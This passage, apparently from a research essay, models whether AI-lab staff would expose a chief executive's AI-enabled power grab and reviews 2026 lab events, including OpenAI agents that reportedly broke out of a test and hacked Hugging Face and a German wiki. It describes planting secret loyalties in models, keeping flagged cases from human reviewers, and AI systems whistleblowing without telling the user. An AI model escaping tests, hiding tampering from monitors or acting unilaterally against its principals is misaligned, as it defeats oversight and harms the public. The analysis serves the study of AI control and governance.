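| Ordinary cost of speaking | 4 | 3.25 |
| Punishment by a successful leader | 16 | 28 |
| Total cost | 25 | 36.25 |
| Decision | Speak | Stay silent |

Halving q halves the expected harm prevented and raises the expected harm to the insider by 45%, because the insider is more likely to end up living under the person they accused. With these values, the insider should speak only if q is above about 54%. The margin is still narrow at 60%. An insider who rated the harm of a takeover at 80 instead of 100 would weigh 24 units of expected harm prevented against 25 units of expected harm to themselves, and stay silent.

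The value of q depends largely on whether anyone who hears the warning can still act on it. The insider's decision depends on what they *believe* q to be, so a leader could keep people quiet just by convincing them that nobody would act.

### The same choice in a fraud

Elizabeth Holmes could threaten the Theranos whistleblowers with lawsuits, but she couldn't have had them arrested, however well her company did. In a fraud, S is therefore close to F. If both are 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the lowest q that justifies speaking falls from 54% to 20%. An insider who thinks q is 30% would then speak, because the benefit of 15 exceeds the cost of 10.

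But an employee would probably care much more about losing their country's democracy than about a fraud. If D were about 37, they would again need q to be at least 54%. A power grab therefore gives people both more reason to speak and more to fear, and whether they are more likely to speak than in a fraud depends on which increases faster. Someone with no family and a second passport might fear the new ruler much less than a colleague with three children.

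In the model, legal protection is also worth much less against a power grab. A law against retaliation can reduce F, but it can't reduce S, because a leader who controlled the state could ignore or repeal it. Even if the law removed F completely, the insider would need q to be above 50%. In the fraud example, a law that removed both costs would halve the requirement, from 20% to 10%. Promises of future rewards have the same weakness, since the insider could collect only if the attempt failed. A promised reward that left the insider 10 better off after a failed attempt would lower the requirement to 42%, which is still more than twice the 20% required in the fraud example without any reward.

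Measures that reduce S would help more. If the insider could report anonymously and had only a 50% chance of being identified, F and S would both halve on average, and the requirement would fall to about 38%. But an anonymous report may be less convincing, which would lower q, and a new regime with the lab's AI systems might be good at identifying the sender. Asylum in another country would also reduce S, although by less if the leader came to dominate other countries.

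Protecting a whistleblower doesn't make anybody act on the report. In Ercole's model, better employment protection leads to more reports, but the number that managers accept doesn't rise, because the protection doesn't change the calculations of managers or colleagues.

*Whistle Blowing*, a formal analysis of the False Claims Act, identifies a gap between what is worthwhile for a whistleblower and what is worthwhile for society. In a takeover, that gap would be enormous. If speaking up has a 30% chance of stopping the takeover (q = 0.3), staying silent may still be sensible for the insider, even though that chance would be worth a great deal to millions of other people.

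### Speaking early or waiting for proof

In an ordinary company, many employees first report internally, assuming an independent compliance department will act, and go to an outside agency if it doesn't, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018). If employees did the same in a power grab, the leader could learn who objects and have time to respond.

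There is a good reason for waiting, which is that the insider may be wrong. Suppose they think there is a probability a that the chief executive is attempting a power grab, and that otherwise he is doing something innocent. If he is innocent, speaking costs 5 and prevents nothing. At q = 0.6 the insider should speak only if:

30a > 25a + 5(1 − a)

This holds when a is above 50%. The calculation leaves out the harm to an innocent person, which would make a decent employee want even more certainty.

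More evidence would make an insider more certain and easier to believe, but collecting it takes time. In the next table, q is the chance that people believe the warning multiplied by the chance that they still have time to act. The insider's estimate of s rises as the scheme progresses. These probabilities are also invented, and the other values are the same as before.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
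|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people believe the warning | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance that there is still time to act | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| q | 27% | 56% | 27% |
| Chance of success without a warning (s) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that the leader wins despite the warning | 7% | 22% | 66% |
| Harm prevented | 2.7 | 28 | 24.3 |
| Total cost | 11.5 | 26.5 | 63.3 |
| Decision | Stay silent | Speak | Stay silent |

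Warning early is by far the safest, because the leader would win and take revenge only 7% of the time. But the insider has little proof then and thinks the scheme will probably fail without a warning, so even this small risk seems too high. Late in the scheme, the proof is excellent, but the leader has nearly won, so the insider stays silent. The insider speaks only in the middle, when the reasons to speak slightly outweigh the risk. In a scheme that lasts two months, the middle might be a couple of weeks, and an insider who spent those weeks looking for a better document would miss the chance.

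Delay can also damage credibility. Lee and Suen (2018), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, model accusations of sexual misconduct, where hard evidence is often lacking. In their model, false accusers are more likely than real victims to wait until someone else has accused the same person, so the public is right to give less weight to delayed reports. An engineer who had kept quiet for months about a chief executive's secret project might meet the same suspicion, although copied server records would help her credibility more than promptly reporting a hunch would.

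Reporting a bare fact, such as missing logs, avoids part of this dilemma because it does less harm if the explanation turns out to be innocent. But the report may sound too dull for anyone to investigate urgently.

### Waiting for a colleague

An insider's calculation changes when other people also know. In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which one participant divided a pot of money and only some of the others knew its size. Those insiders could tell the rest. When the pot was small, they had a selfish reason to tell them, because uninformed participants might reject an offer that looked unfair. When it was large, only altruism could explain telling them.

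Close to 60% of insiders spoke when nobody else could. When a second insider could also speak, the proportion fell to 20% if altruism was the only possible reason to speak. It did not fall if speaking was in the insiders' own interest, even though they could have avoided the cost of speaking by leaving it to the other person.

This gives some hope that insiders would expose a power grab, since they would also be among its victims and would have a selfish reason to stop it. But speaking up in the experiment cost only a small sum of money. An insider who expected prison might decide they were better off staying silent.

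An insider may also hold back because one voice isn't enough. Suppose two people know about a scheme. If only one speaks, q = 0.3, but if both do, q = 0.8, because their accounts support each other. If the colleague stays silent, speaking prevents 15 and brings a loss of 36.25, as before. If the colleague speaks, the attempt still has a 35% chance of success, and a second voice cuts that to 10%. Backing up the colleague therefore prevents 25 and brings a loss of 16. Each should speak only if the other does, so two people who both want to expose the scheme can end up saying nothing because neither knows what the other will do.

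Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, found a similar need to coordinate in a model of an abuser and several possible victims. When the punishment for a convicted abuser is large compared with the benefit of the crime, each victim becomes more willing to report if others do. The reports can then become almost uninformative, and crime becomes common. One of their remedies is to reduce the punishment. This may not work against someone trying to take control of a country, because the benefit could be so large that no punishment is large by comparison.

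Lee and Suen found that a first report can also encourage others, which gives real victims a reason to go first. In the two-person example, an insider who was sure the colleague would follow would weigh a benefit of 40 against a loss of 17.5, so reporting first would be well worth it. But an insider who had never discussed the matter with a colleague could hardly be sure of that, and raising it with the wrong person would alert the leader.

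An information escrow could help. It holds an accusation and passes it to the authorities only when a set number of people have accused the same person. Eight American universities had adopted one such service, Callisto, by 2017. At a lab, two engineers could each deposit a report without knowing about the other, and neither would have to go first. Lee and Suen warn that two reports made through Callisto are less credible than two made outside it, which could discourage some victims if every report had to go through it. Escrow would also fail if only one insider had doubts, and a report waiting for a match would not help against a scheme that will be over in weeks.

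Colleagues who believe a whistleblower may still stay silent. In Ercole's model, a colleague who backs up a report has to give evidence, which invites scrutiny of their own conduct. Some may even build a file of complaints against the whistleblower. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities give to members of a price-fixing cartel who confess. This might suit a lab where dozens of people had approved permissions or switched off monitoring without knowing why. But the value of an amnesty, like that of legal protection, depends on the power grab failing.

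Ercole's theoretical working paper doesn't test these predictions with data, but it draws on NHS scandals. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, executives sent the consultants who had raised the alarm about newborn deaths into mediation with the nurse they had reported, and made them apologise to her in writing. In Ercole's account, each punishment that staff see makes them think managers are more committed to rejecting reports, so fewer people speak up next time. A few harsh dismissals could discourage reporting at an AI lab in the same way, long before its leader attempted anything illegal.

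### What leaders expect insiders to do

Insiders can prevent a power grab without speaking if the leader expects that one of them would. Suppose he values success at 100, failure at −50 and not trying at 0. He should try only if his chance of success is above one third. His chance is 50% if nobody speaks. If ten people have to know, and each independently has a 15% chance of speaking, there is an 80% chance that at least one will. If disclosure has a 60% chance of stopping an attempt that would otherwise succeed, his overall chance of success falls to about 26%, so he shouldn't try.

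The same leader should go ahead if he can manage with three people, because the chance that one of them speaks is only 39% and his chance of success is about 38%. Fear of exposure can therefore lead him to give up the plan, but he will prefer to tell fewer people if it can still work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own systems internally, points out that traditional coups need many conspirators, whereas a small group could run an AI-enabled one.

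Economists have studied this response in ordinary firms. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to a regulator. Moderate rewards for reporting work well. When the rewards are very large, the manager keeps the defect secret, and whistleblowing can fall because the worker doesn't know about it.

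Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024), in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, reach a more mixed conclusion. In their model, stronger incentives to leak lead a manager to divert less money, but also to distort what he tells his employee. Requiring better public disclosure avoids this distortion, because the market then relies less on leaks and the manager has less reason to mislead his staff. Neither model has a manager who can replace the employee with an AI system. In an ordinary firm, secrecy hurts performance because uninformed people do worse work. A lab leader might avoid much of that harm if AI systems did the secret part of the work.

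Political scientists have a similar theory about dictators. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator who can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2009) argues that institutions such as parties and legislatures can support power-sharing in a dictatorship only when the allies' threat to rebel is credible. Lab staff could threaten to expose their leader or to leave, but this would restrain him only while he believed that they would do it and that it would hurt him. If he had moved far enough to push q well below 54%, he could work out that most of them would keep quiet.

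Deterrence also depends on when a leader starts to think of himself as a plotter. A leader who starts out wanting a little less interference from his board won't weigh the prospect of ruling a country against the risk of prison. By the time he does, he may already control the systems he needs to seize power.

Exposure doesn't necessarily make the leader stop. The Turkish plotters brought their coup forward when they realised that somebody had talked. In the numerical example, a leader whose plan has come out still has a 20% chance of winning if he continues, which is worth −20 to him on average. He should continue if giving up would bring the full penalty for failure, −50, but stop if he could step down and lose only 10. Harsh punishment may discourage people from starting a power grab but give those who have started one a reason to finish it.

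### People who speak whatever the odds

The model assumes that insiders care only about consequences. Some people would speak because they thought it was their duty, even if it did no good. To include this, we can add a term M to the left side of the formula for how much the person values having spoken, or would hate themselves for keeping quiet. At q = 0.3, the insider then speaks if M is above 21.25. Someone with M above 47.5 would speak even if they were certain it would achieve nothing.

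There is evidence that some insiders act on conscience despite the risk to themselves. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that, in the survey of US federal employees that linked moral concerns to reporting, those concerns mattered more than fear of reprisal, feelings about the employer, or satisfaction with recognition and rewards. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement is also hard to explain by financial motives. But *The Sound of Silence*, from the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, cites scholars who think fear of reprisal strongly deters people from acting on their conscience. The federal employees in the American survey were also thinking of ordinary reprisals, such as a bad posting or a lost promotion, so their answers can't show how many would have spoken if the person they accused might soon control the police.

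Most people probably don't make the calculation the model describes. They may act on anger, copy a colleague they respect, or put the question off until it is too late. Nobody in the middle of a plot could estimate s or q with any confidence either. The model is most useful for showing which changes would matter. Any insider who cares about results should become more willing to speak if the warning is more likely to work or if a victorious leader is less able to find them.

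A few people with a strong sense of duty could make a large difference, but they might not learn of the plan. If 5% of the staff would speak whatever the odds, a lab of 1,000 would have 50 such people. A leader who picked five helpers at random would have only a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a smaller chance if he picked the most loyal people. Those left out would learn of the plan only by accident, as an engineer might while tracing an unexplained use of computing power.

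## What staff at frontier AI labs have done so far

No employee of a frontier AI lab is publicly known to have exposed an attempted power grab there. Lab staff have complained, often in public, about safety, secrecy and the speed of development. These complaints were about other matters, so they are weaker evidence than a real case would be, but they come from the people who would have to expose a power grab.

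### Open letters

In June 2024, 13 people published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's claim that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories asked the labs to tolerate open criticism and not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

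The letter made no specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the lack of detail, though the signatories said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Former employees were more specific later that summer, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns.

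The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had many more signatories. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the software company Hugging Face. More than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies then signed the letter, which called for slowing the most advanced development so that safety work could catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). That number is large for the industry, since Anthropic employed only about 5,300 people that September. But signing a petition with a thousand colleagues is much safer than being the only person to report the chief executive.

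### Resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. The headline of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls him a whistleblower, but he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what competition would push the company to do next.

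Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A Volkswagen manager probably would not have made a similar public admission about the company's diesel engines.

An earlier wave of departures came after Sam Altman's return to OpenAI. By May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with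 three outside researchers. Jan Leike, who resigned as co-head of the team working on controlling future systems, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Former staff have also fought over who controls a lab, an issue closer to a power grab. In 2025 a group of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, opposed OpenAI's plan to free its business from its non-profit parent's control. Fortune reports that they signed an open letter and that several also joined a court brief accusing the company of betraying its mission. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control. It is not known how much the former employees contributed to that decision. OpenAI had announced the plan itself, so they had nothing to expose, and the OpenAI signatories Fortune named had all left the company.

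### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three wanted to preserve the "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works, because people can read it to catch misbehaviour. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on the subject before they joined OpenAI, and Wang was a co-author.

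That summer, staff at several labs were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel with about two dozen colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, to whom he sent a version without company secrets.

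Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source within weeks. Its security team called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read what the researchers had written to him on Signal. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later the company summoned all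 three to separate meetings and fired them. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. In a statement that Financial Express printed in full, the company's research leaders said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also told NPR that each of them had broken its rules more than once. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has published no evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

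The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to the board and OpenAI's safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Greenblatt also denies leaking. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting. By her account, she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so the public has no explanation of what Wang did wrong.

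Outsiders can't tell which side is right. Somebody apparently leaked information about Astra, and the firings came weeks after the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, so the company had reasons to worry about security. But a company that wanted to get rid of three awkward employees could have given the same vague explanation. Disappearing messages are common in Silicon Valley, as Korbak points out, but they also removed evidence that might have cleared the researchers.

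The fired researchers probably had little legal protection. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether the firings were right.

The dispute reached Congress on 29 October, when 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November and to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was one of 80 known incidents (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied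 that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had found.

OpenAI has not used the researchers' dismissal as an excuse to shut out independent auditors, as the researchers had feared it would. In October it said it had run a pilot with staff from METR and Redwood, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Inc. Russia reports that another pilot in November included METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. OpenAI can still withhold material from them, and Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance.

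### What happened to concerns raised inside the labs

When the 2024 letter appeared, OpenAI said it already had an anonymous hotline. The evidence on whether staff trust such channels, and whether managers act on what they hear, comes from a few people's experiences. No figure exists for how many employees used a channel and were satisfied.

In the best-documented case, two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Casar's letter, which cites the *New York Times*, the executives answered that they needed quick testing to keep the releases on schedule. The two employees were right about the danger. OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the incident with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

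After Altman's return in 2023, an outside investigation cleared him to rejoin the board. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators. Such a channel matters most when the accusation is against the chief executive. Balesni had better access than most staff would have, since he could take his concerns to a board member and a senior executive, but he lost his job within about two months.

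Three people's accounts of their own dismissal can't show how common retaliation is. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders, but he doesn't say how many. OpenAI's leaders say that "spirited and highly critical" debates happen every day. Both accounts could be true if staff feel free to argue with one another but not to contact an auditor.

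Outsiders rather than employees brought some incidents to light. Hugging Face disclosed its own breach before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki, which the public learned from independent researchers. Nolan says OpenAI had reportedly known for months, while Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, says it kept quiet for weeks. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, and his two co-authors also support whistleblowers. They therefore have a cause to advance, but the sequence of events doesn't depend on their opinion of OpenAI.

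We can use the simple exposure model to roughly interpret that silence. Suppose 30 employees knew about the wiki incident for three months, or 7.5 person-years. If each had a 2% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that all of them stayed quiet was about 86%, so we can learn almost nothing from their silence. If each had a 50% chance per year, the chance was only about 2%. The number of people is a guess, but the incident makes it hard to believe that lab staff expose every embarrassing secret quickly. Some of them may have trusted the company to disclose it, and a plot to take over a government would be far more serious than the wiki incident.

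The Astra story points the other way. If the report was broadly accurate, an insider told a journalist about one of the company's most closely guarded secrets before the model's public launch. Nobody has publicly identified that person. (OpenAI's chief scientist called the article "confused".)

### Warnings that a chief executive can agree with

Lab leaders have often agreed with their critics. After Coxon's resignation, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed pacing. OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with the recommendations in the letter from the people they had just fired. When an employee warns that the whole industry is moving too fast, their boss may agree, and the proposed remedy is for everyone to slow down together.

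Accusing a chief executive of plotting to control the government is different from signing the July letter, because the executive could not endorse the accusation and would have every reason to discredit the accuser. The closest insiders have come to this was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and nearly the whole staff sided with him. The letter is therefore poor evidence that its signers would report their own chief executive, though it is better evidence that they are paying attention and know like-minded people at other labs whom they could ask for advice.

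More than a hundred million people may have seen Coxon's post, although it revealed no secret. It appeared only days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which he described as a shock. An accusation of a power grab might get similar attention if it followed an alarming event. But an engineer accusing a chief executive would need proof, whereas politicians could respond to Coxon without establishing whether any particular person was guilty.

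### What would make lab staff speak, and what would stop them

The labs hire some people who already worry about AI. Korbak and Balesni, for example, had published their concerns about monitoring before OpenAI recruited them. Such employees are more likely to look for problems and to recognise them.

But critics also tend to leave. Transformer noted that Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Leike and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe appeared not to have signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. All four had left OpenAI by May 2024. This can happen without a purge, because people who distrust a leader have their own reasons to leave. Some of the people most suspicious of a leader may therefore be gone when a plot begins, although they can still help insiders who contact them. New recruits, such as Korbak and Balesni, partly replace them.

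Many lab employees have read about the concentration of power, and OpenAI's charter mentions it. Coxon objected that a private company shouldn't be starting such a gamble from its own Slack, according to *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. People who already have a name for the danger should recognise it sooner than the Boeing engineers who each handled a piece of MCAS.

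The same knowledge can make people loyal. Coxon wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic understand the risks well but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they believe they have to get there first. This is one departing employee's account of thousands of people. But someone who does believe this could see a power grab by their own chief executive as the least bad outcome, particularly if he said a rival or China was about to do the same. Theranos employees could not have justified fake blood tests by arguing that a competitor's fake tests would be worse.

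Awareness also helps only if people can see evidence of a problem. Labs share the design of their models only with those who need to know it, and withhold it even from friendly outsiders. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access", but told its employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. This is a sensible commercial precaution, but a leader who wanted to hide a secret loyalty in a model could use the same rule to keep auditors and most staff from seeing the relevant part.

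**Jobs and money.** A researcher fired by one lab may find work at a rival, a university or a non-profit. Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund. Greenblatt, whom OpenAI suspected of leaking, later joined METR. Many Boeing engineers had fewer other employers to choose from, and fewer of them had savings from selling shares. Coxon's willingness to leave before his shares vested suggests that the prospect of wealth doesn't keep everyone at a lab, although he had only four months to get used to that prospect.

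Staff can resign easily because other jobs are available, but they lose access to evidence when they leave. Employers in California can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, and the October firings show how quickly that can happen. An employee who asked an awkward question could lose their badge and laptop the same day. Other labs might also hesitate to hire someone fired for mishandling secrets, since they have secrets of their own. The prospect of another job is much less reassuring for an employee on a work visa, who might have to leave the country.

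Lab researchers often know people at safety non-profits, and some know reporters. An engineer who suspected something could ask a friend at Redwood what to make of it, whereas Erika Cheung at Theranos had nobody comparable to call about the Edison, the company's blood-testing device. These contacts are probably the labs' largest advantage over an ordinary company. They could shorten the months that insiders usually spend wondering whether they have understood what they saw.

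It is also the advantage that OpenAI's leak investigation damaged most. By Korbak's account, it was enough for the security team that he had used an unapproved channel to talk to someone he was supposed to work with, and they didn't need to prove he had passed on a secret. Wang worries that employees will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would help honest employees, but would also make it easier for a leader to call any other contact a breach.

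Real labs have good reason to worry about leaks and spies, so their staff would easily believe the OpenBrain chief executive's story of a spy hunt and might even unlock their phones to help.

**Public argument.** Staff at the labs are used to disagreeing publicly with their employers, as Hubinger did. This makes it socially easier to object in public for the first time, and it gives critics a reputation that could make a later accusation more credible. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, had to argue in private and were little known outside the company.

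People who constantly hear that AI might kill everyone may not notice when an employee says something more specific. A vague post about a lab's leaders having too much power would look like many others. The labs also tolerate general argument much better than disclosing confidential information. Hubinger could say that Anthropic had no plan without doing that, but an engineer who posted server records showing a hidden copy of a model would be breaking the company's rules. The engineer would probably do better to send the records to a regulator before posting anything, since the law is more likely to protect that and an investigator could check whether the copy existed.

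## How many people would need to know

Lab staff can expose a plan only if some of them know about it. The frauds and plots that became public needed many people. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted files, hundreds of officials knew about the warrantless wiretapping, and more than 8,000 Turkish military personnel took part in the 2016 coup attempt. A lab leader might get AI systems to do most of the equivalent work.

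### Replacing the people who could refuse

Davidson and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Their clearest example is a private army. Building one today takes many people a long time, so the authorities would notice and shut it down. If AI systems designed the weapons and robots ran the factories, no engineer or machinist would be there to refuse the work or call a newspaper.

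For the army, the argument requires robots that can do nearly all manual work, which don't exist yet. Even then, other companies would supply the land, metal and electricity, and some of their staff might wonder what the supplies were for. Davidson and colleagues' fictional chief executive avoids suspicion by building his factories openly for ordinary business and converting them later. The argument is strongest inside the lab, because altering a model's training needs no deliveries and so is easier to hide.

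### Who knows in each version of the plot

In the AI Futures scenario, published in October 2025, the chief executive lacks the technical skill to plant a secret loyalty, and he isn't comfortable asking his engineers for something that could be treason. In an ordinary company, the plan might have ended there. But AI already does most of the lab's software research, so he asks the AI to plant it. The only people who help him are the few employees he misleads into granting him access.

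AI Futures Project also considers versions in which the chief executive has help. He could recruit senior people, such as the heads of security and alignment, or a team of devoted junior staff. If the company had a strong enough personality cult and he had already sidelined the likely whistleblowers, much of the work could happen openly. AI Futures Project is unsure whether a small group is more likely to succeed than a lone leader. A group has more permissions between them and leaves fewer colleagues outside the plot to report it, but powerful AI may make allies unnecessary.

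The paper gives no estimate of how many people would know in each version, so the numbers below are guesses. The chances come from the simple exposure model, assuming the scheme lasts two months.

| Version | People who understand the plan | Chance of exposure if each has a 2% rate per year | If each has a 50% rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone leader, helpers who each see one harmless piece | 0 | 0% | 0% |
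| Small group of senior people | 5 | 2% | 34% |
| Team of devoted junior staff | 20 | 6% | 81% |
| Human researchers plant the loyalty themselves | 50 | 15% | 98% |
| Openly loyal company | 1,000 | 96% | nearly 100% |

The last row is the least reliable, because staff who admire the leader may see nothing to expose. The second row could be too pessimistic. At the pace of the Ukraine complaint (one report from about a dozen people in 18 days), five informed people would have about a three in four chance of exposing a two-month plot.

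The zero in the first row assumes that no helper works out what is going on. If four employees each had a 10% chance of working it out, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did. Comparing notes would improve their chances, but the cover story of a confidential spy hunt gives them a good reason not to.

### How much lab work people still direct

OpenAI's own figures suggest that a leader acting alone would have struggled to carry out a power grab at an AI lab in 2026. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. But more than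 half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities and decided whether to train or release a system.

Anthropic rates its research and development on a six-level scale designed by the research organisation Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February, and none was at level 5. Human review of code had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so people were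 still reviewing much of what the AI produced.

The companies reported these figures themselves, and the figures measure how much work AI does, not how many people would notice tampering. "A person supervises" could mean one person supervising dozens of agents, and that person could be the leader. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, nearly six for each of its employees. Its after-the-fact monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a human. Somebody who could change which cases counted as urgent might keep a case from reaching human reviewers without switching anything off.

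People also see less of each other's work. OpenAI says that several teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments had fewer visitors in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. A colleague who helped with an experiment might have asked what it was for.

The number of potential witnesses could fall much further. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes one future in which people keep control of a lab's direction but 100 of them do the work of 10,000 or more. Suppose one employee in a hundred needs to know about a plot, and each person who knows has a 2% chance per year of exposing it. The chance of exposure within two months would be about 28% in a lab of 10,000 and 0.3% in a lab of 100.

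Labs could deliberately keep people involved. Davidson and colleagues recommend that different human teams control different stages of development even after AI could run all of them, and that several people review any code used to build a model. Outside evaluators like METR's could add witnesses, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to admit several such organisations. A leader would find it harder to choose outsiders for their loyalty.

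### Asking AI systems to report misconduct

If AI systems take over people's work, they will also see what those people would have seen. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an online essay, proposes that labs give the AI systems that already write code or run experiments for them a channel for reporting misconduct, and train them to use it. In the essay's example, an agent that is speeding up a training process finds that an outside account can reach unreleased models. It traces the change to the employee who gave it the task, who has also disabled the security alerts, and reports this without telling him.

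The case for the proposal is that employees may lose the detailed knowledge they would need to recognise wrongdoing, and that those who do recognise it can suffer badly for reporting it, whereas an AI system has no career or shares to lose. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that AI systems alert independent outsiders if somebody asks for help with a coup.

The labs' current rules discourage AI models from exposing wrongdoing on their own. OpenAI's specification for its models forbids them to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its AI model, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 called the whistleblowing seen in tests "unintended behavior".

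### The Atlas test

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated version of Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, assisted a safety team. It had instructions to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Another AI system played all the human colleagues from a detailed script, under which they were not allowed to suggest telling anyone outside.

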